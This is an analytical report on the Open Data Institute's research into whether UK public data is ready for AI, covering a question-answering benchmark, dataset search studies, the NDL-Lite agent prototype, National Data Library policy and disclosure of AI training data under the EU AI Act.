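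The team put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four of OpenAI's. A small program first picked out answers in which the model abstained, meaning that it declined to answer or professed not to know. For the rest, Llama 3.1 8B split both the model's answer and the expected answer into single facts, then judged which of the model's claims the expected answer supported. If the expected answer contains $K$ facts, and the model makes $\hat{K}$ claims of which $S$ have support, the score combines two fractions:

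$$P = \frac{S}{\hat{K}}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the model's claims that are supported, and $R$ measures how much of the expected answer the model covered. If the expected answer has five facts and a model makes eight claims, four of them supported, then $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 0.8 and the score is 0.62. Verbosity is $\hat{K} - K$, the number of extra claims.

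These are the results when the models had no sample answers to imitate:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Abstained | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
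| o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The newest of these, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are about a year old, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024.

The most important pattern is the gap between medians and means. At least half of GPT-5.2's answers scored 0.96 or more, but enough scored very badly to pull the average down to 0.81. The models almost never abstain, so users get little warning of bad answers. Even the low abstention rates in the table may be too high, since the program wrongly flagged about 0.7% of proper answers as abstentions.

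The scores look too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16.6 more claims than the expected answer on average, yet its mean score of 0.87 is possible only if the judge accepted at least 77% of its claims. A typical expected answer would need to contain more than 50 facts to support that many separate claims, but it is only about 500 characters long. The judge must therefore have accepted a lot of repetition, or many claims that the expected answer didn't contain. Under the formula as written, a model that repeated one correct fact $K$ times would get full marks, although Majithia and colleagues say that the metric penalises redundancy.

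Llama 3.1 8B also judged its own answers, which the paper acknowledges may have raised its score. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that small open models compete with large commercial ones.

The team then gave each model three sample answers to imitate. Six models gave shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower, though the average score across all 11 models barely changed. Simperl infers in her slides that encouraging models to be brief may make them less accurate. The five models may also have scored lower because shorter answers tend to cover fewer of the expected facts, even when everything in them is true.

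None of the models could search the web in these tests, so the benchmark measures memory. A chatbot that opens the right gov.uk page could do much better, and the team plans to add tests with search. It also plans to update the expected answers regularly, because a model that gives this year's benefit rate would lose marks if the expected answer came from last year's page.

### Searching for datasets

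Statistics can be harder for a user to find than an explanation of a rule, because the right table may have an obscure title. Simperl's group distinguishes between chatbot requests that name a dataset, describe one, or only imply a need for data. Someone curious about local police staffing, for example, may need a table called "Police Force Strength".

*Keywords are not always the key* (2025), by Gan, Das, Walker and Simperl, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write one query of each kind for 255 datasets from London's data portal. The description was the most useful part of the metadata for finding the right dataset, ahead of keywords and topics. When an LLM rewrote the descriptions using the metadata and samples of the data, the right dataset ranked first about 20% more often than with the publishers' own text. However, Gemini wrote the queries from the datasets' titles, so some quote the title in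 full, which makes the search easier than it would be for most real users.

*Less Is More?* (2026), a follow-up study of 252 datasets from the EU's portal, found that giving the LLM a dataset's column names as well as its title often made the descriptions worse. Adding sample rows kept the descriptions closer to the data but did not make them better for human readers. Another AI model did most of the grading.

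The group's largest test of dataset search has about 7,000 datasets and 20,000 queries, which describe or imply the data without naming it. It also uses the EU's portal, so it is only indirect evidence about UK data. Simperl reports that models working from memory "do not work for real dataset search tasks". Systems that search the portal first and give the results to a model did better when the metadata was good. Letting a model reason about the results helped further, but the task remains unsolved. Her slides include no scores for this benchmark, so the size of these differences is unclear. An AI model wrote the queries from the datasets' metadata, which probably favours systems that search it.

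### NDL-Lite

In March 2026 the ODI went from testing models to building NDL-Lite for them to use. NDL-Lite is a small working version of the National Data Library, the government's planned service for public-sector data. It holds 38GB of data from over 100,000 files, collected from six public sources, including data.gov.uk and the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Processing the data took four months, as Sim reports in *UK's National Data Library Faces Data Quality Challenges in Early Trial*.

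The ODI's software, described in its *NDL Core Data Pipeline*, downloads the files, cleans them and puts them into consistent formats, following the ODI's framework for AI-ready data. It then computes an "embedding" for each item, which is a list of numbers representing the item's meaning. Items with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for "car crime" can find a table on vehicle theft. People can search the collection, and so can AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as search and code.

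In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Simperl gives a successful example. An agent combined official data on electric vehicle charging points with transcripts of parliamentary debates and, in under a minute, wrote a short report on business opportunities in rural charging. She doesn't mention whether anyone checked the report.

The agent struggled with crime statistics. A search returned datasets that looked relevant, but local authorities had published many of them separately, without a shared standard, so the agent could not combine them. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not been updated since 2018. A newer version existed, but it was not available through the ONS's API, and the ODI could not properly add it to the prototype. Horton (2026), in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI*, adds that even tracing recorded crimes to charges or convictions was difficult.

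The ONS's economic statistics were much easier to use. They had no attached metadata either, but their titles were clear and their tables clean and up to date. This suggests that a publisher with little money should fix titles and tables before adopting a format such as Croissant.

The ODI claims that agents often used other sources instead of government data, which Horton identifies as news articles and commercial databases. Neither Simperl's article nor the ODI's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* reports how many agent runs the claim is based on, which models were used or how often this happened. The claim is therefore best read as an observation from building the prototype.

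The claim that agents "choose" to avoid government data also conflates several kinds of failure. An agent may fail to find the official table, fail to open it, or open it and find that the data ends in 2018. In the last case, looking elsewhere is sensible. The alternative source isn't necessarily wrong either, since a news article may be quoting the latest official figure. To show harm, the ODI would need to compare the agents' answers with the correct statistics.

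### Could stronger agents cope with untidy data?

Agents are improving quickly, and a good human analyst would solve some of the problems in NDL-Lite. Researchers are already designing agents to cope with poor metadata. The system in *PublicAgent* (2025) searches portals such as data.gov in the US and writes its own description of a dataset from the column names, the first five rows and sample values. *A Reference Architecture for Agentic Hybrid Retrieval in Dataset Search* (2026) proposes an agent that searches repeatedly, by meaning as well as by keyword, so that it can find datasets even when the user and the publisher use different words. Simperl's own results support this approach, because descriptions written by an LLM worked better than the publishers'. If agents can do this reliably, governments may not need to rewrite thousands of old records by hand.

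Benchmark results may overstate agents' progress. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) tests data analysis on tables from 53 open data platforms, but it includes only datasets that have a description and at least one table with more than 5,000 records. A high score is therefore weak evidence that agents can handle the undocumented files that caused trouble for the ODI.

Agents also cannot recover figures that nobody has published. At best, an agent can notice the gap and tell the user. *OGD4All* (2026), a system for answering questions about geographical data, allows for this by stopping when no dataset fits. An agent also depends on the publisher to notice that a current figure is missing. If a table has no date, the agent may present an old figure as the current one, and a more fluent agent would only make the mistake more convincing.

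A stronger agent could probably sort out the crime data's vague titles and mixed date formats, and it might have found the newer Home Office figures by looking beyond the ONS's API. But it could not reliably add up local statistics if the authorities counted different things and did not explain how. Dead links are a problem for every agent, and O'Malley reports in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is* that data.gov.uk had as many as 8,000 by one count. The government has since relaunched the portal under the National Data Library name and started to repair it.

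## How does the research feed the Open Data Institute's positions on AI policy?

Long before it built NDL-Lite, the ODI asked for a National Data Library that AI systems could use. The Labour Party had promised a library in its 2024 manifesto, and that August the ODI sent the new government its views on what the library should contain. Digitalisation World's *Fundamental issues* lists five broader requests from the ODI to the same government: wide access to well-governed data, enforcement of data protection and labour rights in the data supply chain, more say for people in how AI uses data, an updated intellectual property regime, and more transparency about the data used to train high-risk models. Simperl's research supports some of these requests much better than others, and several of the studies came out after the ODI had taken its position.

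### A National Data Library

*How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science* (Meroño-Peñuela, Massey and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for such a library. Simperl is the last of its four authors. An expert panel recognised the paper as a successful entry to a competition set up by the research charity Wellcome and the Economic and Social Research Council.

Under the design, publishers would first describe each dataset in standard vocabularies, including Croissant and DCAT, the catalogue standard that data.gov.uk already uses. Other vocabularies would cover who controls personal data, what a licence permits and what problems users have found. Analysis tools would then check the data itself for outliers, biases and gaps, so that the record did not depend only on the publisher's description. A researcher who noticed that a dataset under-represented some group could add a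 warning to its metadata.

The library would also host a few AI models trained on its data and test them regularly. If a model gave biased or harmful answers, staff could trace the problem to a dataset and label that dataset. AI would also do routine work, such as removing duplicates, converting file formats and matching fields that have different names but the same meaning.

The paper suggests federated learning for data too sensitive to share. A central server sends a copy of a model to each organisation that holds data. Each organisation trains its copy on its own records and returns only the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The server merges the weights, sends out the new version and repeats the cycle until the model stops changing much. The records never leave their owners, but the weights can reveal something about the records, so sensitive data would need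 further protection.

Every request for data would have to comply with a public charter. This requirement follows the example of Camden in London, where 20 members of the public designed a charter for the council's use of data. The argument for this part of the plan is based on principle. In the paper's other example, the eye-scan repository INSIGHT, the board advises on requests for data.

Nobody has tested the architecture as a whole. The best evidence for any part of it comes from the group's work on dataset search, where descriptions written by an AI model made datasets easier to find. The ODI's later research supports the case for a library but undermines the claim that its first datasets were nearly ready. Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues name data.gov.uk as an example of the high-quality public data to start with, and the ODI's 2024 evidence called such data "fairly well-structured",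 but the crime statistics in NDL-Lite turned out to be far less orderly.

#### The Tony Blair Institute's alternative

In February 2025 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that the former prime minister founded, published *Governing in the Age of AI* with The Entrepreneurs Network (Johnson and Refsum, 2025). The plan would begin with administrative data, the records that government creates when it collects taxes, pays benefits or runs schools. Linking health and welfare records, for example, could help design support for people returning to work. Johnson and Refsum estimate that £200 million spent on linking data could bring £1 billion in benefits at first and up to £13 billion a year at full scale. The £13 billion figure is an average of projected benefits up to 2050, so it depends heavily on uses that nobody has yet developed.

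| | ODI | Tony Blair Institute | The library in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data | Open data, secure research environments, cultural collections | Administrative records | Open data |
| Storage | With the original holders | With the original holders | With the original publishers |
| Linking records about a person | Methods suited to each use, with more personal control | One consistent number across government | Pilot projects only |
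| Access | Wary of fees that shut people out | Reader pass and tiered fees | No approval needed for most datasets |
| Governance | Charter written with the public | Independent body under its own Act | Part of a government department |

In its reply, the ODI welcomed the phased approach and the help for organisations that hold data. It thought the five-year timetable left too little time for proper public consultation. It accepted that there was a case for charging industry, but worried that fees would decide who benefits from public data.

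The sharpest disagreement is over the personal number, a universal identifier that the ODI argues could create a central point of weakness and shift power away from individuals. Without one, software has to match people by details such as name and date of birth, which produces errors. The ODI gives no evidence in its reply on how the two risks compare. It prefers technologies such as Solid, a standard that lets people keep their data in their own online stores and decide who sees it. The ODI is Solid's custodian, and Simperl similarly co-chairs the group behind Croissant. The recommendations may still be sound, but the government should compare both standards with alternatives that the ODI doesn't help run.

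#### What opened

The library that ministers launched in June 2026 is much smaller than either plan. It is a rebuilt data.gov.uk that offered only non-personal, aggregated data at launch, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026). Separate "kickstarter" projects are exploring how to connect more sensitive records. One project, involving councils in Leeds, London and the Liverpool area, looks at whether linking health, education and childcare data could help prepare children for school.

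By October the portal had more than 80 new pages that gather data on common topics and listed over 46,000 other datasets, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026). An MP had asked how many datasets had reached accredited researchers and commercial developers, and how long they typically waited. The minister gave neither figure, but said that most of the data is available instantly and that the department does not track discussions about licences between users and publishers.

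The clearest improvement is in the links. Lanman and Panayotova (2026) report in *The National Data Library* that the team cut the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%, partly by removing 60,818 of them. Users now waste less time, but most of the lost data is still unavailable, and in many cases it no longer exists.

The National Data Library's roadmap (2026) covers several faults the ODI found in NDL-Lite. The team is rebuilding the search so that it finds current data, and testing ways to collect fuller metadata from publishers. It plans to make APIs easier to find next. AI features are a long-term aim without a firm commitment. The roadmap excludes mandatory standards, though, so the library cannot make local authorities publish crime figures in a common form, and the ODI's agent failed because they don't.

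The library has also changed departments. In July 2026 the prime minister split up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been building it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) puts the Government Digital Service in the culture department and AI strategy in the Cabinet Office. The library went to the culture department, so it is now separate from the AI policy it is meant to support. The library's outside advisory group ended in September. The UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) lists no ODI staff among the members.

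### Disclosure of training data

The ODI's demand for disclosure has the most evidence behind it, much of it from outside the institute. In October 2023, Stanford researchers found that the makers of ten leading AI models revealed especially little about their data. Worth, Snaith, Simperl and two colleagues (2024) extended that analysis in *AI Data Transparency* to systems that had caused public concern. According to the ODI, they checked 54 systems involved in recorded AI incidents and found that low transparency was widespread. The sample is not representative of all AI systems, but it covers ones that outsiders have good reason to investigate.

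The ODI then created an AI Data Transparency Index and graded the providers of 22 models. Five had high maturity, which meant they provided detailed, accessible documentation, used transparency tools consistently and explained their development choices. Six had medium maturity because they met some criteria but were inconsistent. The remaining 11 gave limited or poor information.

A single grade cannot show who benefits from the documentation. A novelist may want to know whether a model was trained on her books, while a hospital may want to know which patients the data covers. Participants at an ODI workshop raised this problem of multiple audiences while the index was in development.

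#### A falling average

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grew out of the Stanford study, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twenty of these cover data, including the five largest sources of licensed material and the pay of people who produce training examples. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

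Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which scored below the previous average. But companies in both editions also did worse. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some stopped publishing facts they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, for instance, revealed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

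The average covers far more than data, so it does not directly confirm the ODI's grades. However, Wan and colleagues find that training data is among the topics companies are most secretive about. They also show that companies that release their models for download are not always open about how they made them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their models but averaged only 30.

#### What happened when disclosure became compulsory

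The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Regulators could not enforce it until August 2026.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found that only a handful of providers had published the required summaries early on. The examples were good enough to show that a high-quality summary is feasible. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none at that stage, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*.

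Developers published more summaries once enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 by 7 August 2026, according to its report *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one. New models account for some of the increase, but the major developers' change of course suggests that the threat of fines achieved more than a voluntary index had.

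The summaries are mostly poor. AIAL has graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness, and only 11 scored above a C+ for usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small French company, received an A+ on both for one of its summaries. When the EU was drafting its code of practice for these models, the ODI asked it to let small firms report approximate figures because they have limited resources. That may still be fair, but the grades suggest that a lack of resources does not explain why the large companies' summaries are vague.

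#### Why developers withhold the information

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model's training, including its dataset. Data selection can give a company a commercial advantage, which it could lose if a rival copied its mixture of sources. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* proposes less flattering explanations for companies' silence over EU summaries. They may have been waiting for someone else to publish first, and may not want to admit that they all rely on much the same public material.

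Legal risk is another likely motive for secrecy. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in 2025. A detailed list of sources would help other rights holders decide whether to sue, which is partly why campaigners want one. Competition and copyright therefore justify different limits on disclosure. A company could keep its exact mixture of data secret from competitors and still name the main collections it used. But no summary can satisfy rights holders if it hides whether their work is in the data.

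### Laws that cover data as well as models

Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. The ODI's requests also cover the people and organisations that supply data. A law that applies only to powerful models could fail to protect underpaid data labellers or publishers whose licences are ignored.

Little research supports these requests. Simperl's crowdsourcing studies measured how accurately paid workers judged data, not how the workers were treated. The request for public influence draws on the participatory data programme, which has many examples but few measured effects. The positions on labour rights and intellectual property are mainly judgements about fairness, so better experiments on datasets would not settle them.

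The Data (Use and Access) Bill was an early chance to put some of this into law. Peers voted repeatedly to make AI developers disclose the copyright works they used, which would have partly met the ODI's request for transparency. The government resisted, and the Act passed in June 2025 only requires ministers to report on the subject. It does support more "smart data" schemes, which let customers share information that companies hold about them. The ODI had praised such schemes in its 2024 evidence for building a community of users around data. Ministers postponed the separate AI bill in 2025. The ODI can point to results on compulsory disclosure in the EU, but the UK's data Act contains no equivalent duty.

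### Has government practice changed?

Government documents cite the ODI. The UK government attributes the four "pillars" in its January 2026 guidance on AI-ready datasets to the ODI's framework. Officials also interviewed the ODI, which said that many public datasets lack APIs and version control because departments publish them for transparency rather than for use by machines. A week later, the UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update, named the ODI among the organisations whose reports had informed its plans.

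Neither document shows how much difference the ODI made. The progress update also lists the Tony Blair Institute, whose plan conflicts with the ODI's on identifiers and fees. The guidance has other contributors, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, and adds technical advice of its own. Its practical recommendations on metadata are for DCAT and Dublin Core, two older standards, rather than Croissant, which the ODI promotes. Departments can use the guidance to assess themselves, and the library's roadmap rules out forcing standards on them.

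Simperl also has less formal channels, such as a symposium on the library that King's hosted in June 2025 for civil servants, researchers, companies and charities. *Developing the UK National Data Library for public benefit* (Worth, Gurumoorthy and Simperl, 2025) describes the event. Influence of this kind is hard to trace. For example, the library team may have tackled broken links because of the ODI's criticism, but its own user research had already identified them as the biggest complaint.

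The Government Digital Service studied whether AI could use the National Archives' legislation and court judgments, and found the data "already close to being AI ready". Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) attributes this to high-quality data, skilled staff and good leadership. The project finished its first phase in April 2026, three months after the guidance appeared, so the guidance is unlikely to explain the quality of the data. The next phase will build on the guidance, which will give the ODI's framework an indirect role in the project.

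The case also limits what the ODI can conclude from NDL-Lite, because crime statistics come from many bodies with different practices, whereas the Archives has long managed its legal records carefully. Some public data may need only a better connection to AI tools. At an event with 40 lawyers, officials and engineers, the Government Digital Service tried the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data. It reported early signs of a significant improvement in answers but gave no scores. It also warned public bodies against spending heavily on technology that AI companies may soon overtake, which is a reasonable objection to the more elaborate parts of the 2025 architecture.

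### The funders

DSIT helped fund the ODI's work while taking its advice on the library. Companies such as SAP and Microsoft also have a stake in related projects.

A government grant could discourage criticism, but in March 2026, when DSIT was still in charge of the library, the ODI published the finding that important public data was not ready for AI. The ODI also has an incentive to find fault, because it advises organisations on how to improve their data and stands to gain work when a study shows that the data is poor. On broken links, though, the government's own figures support the ODI.
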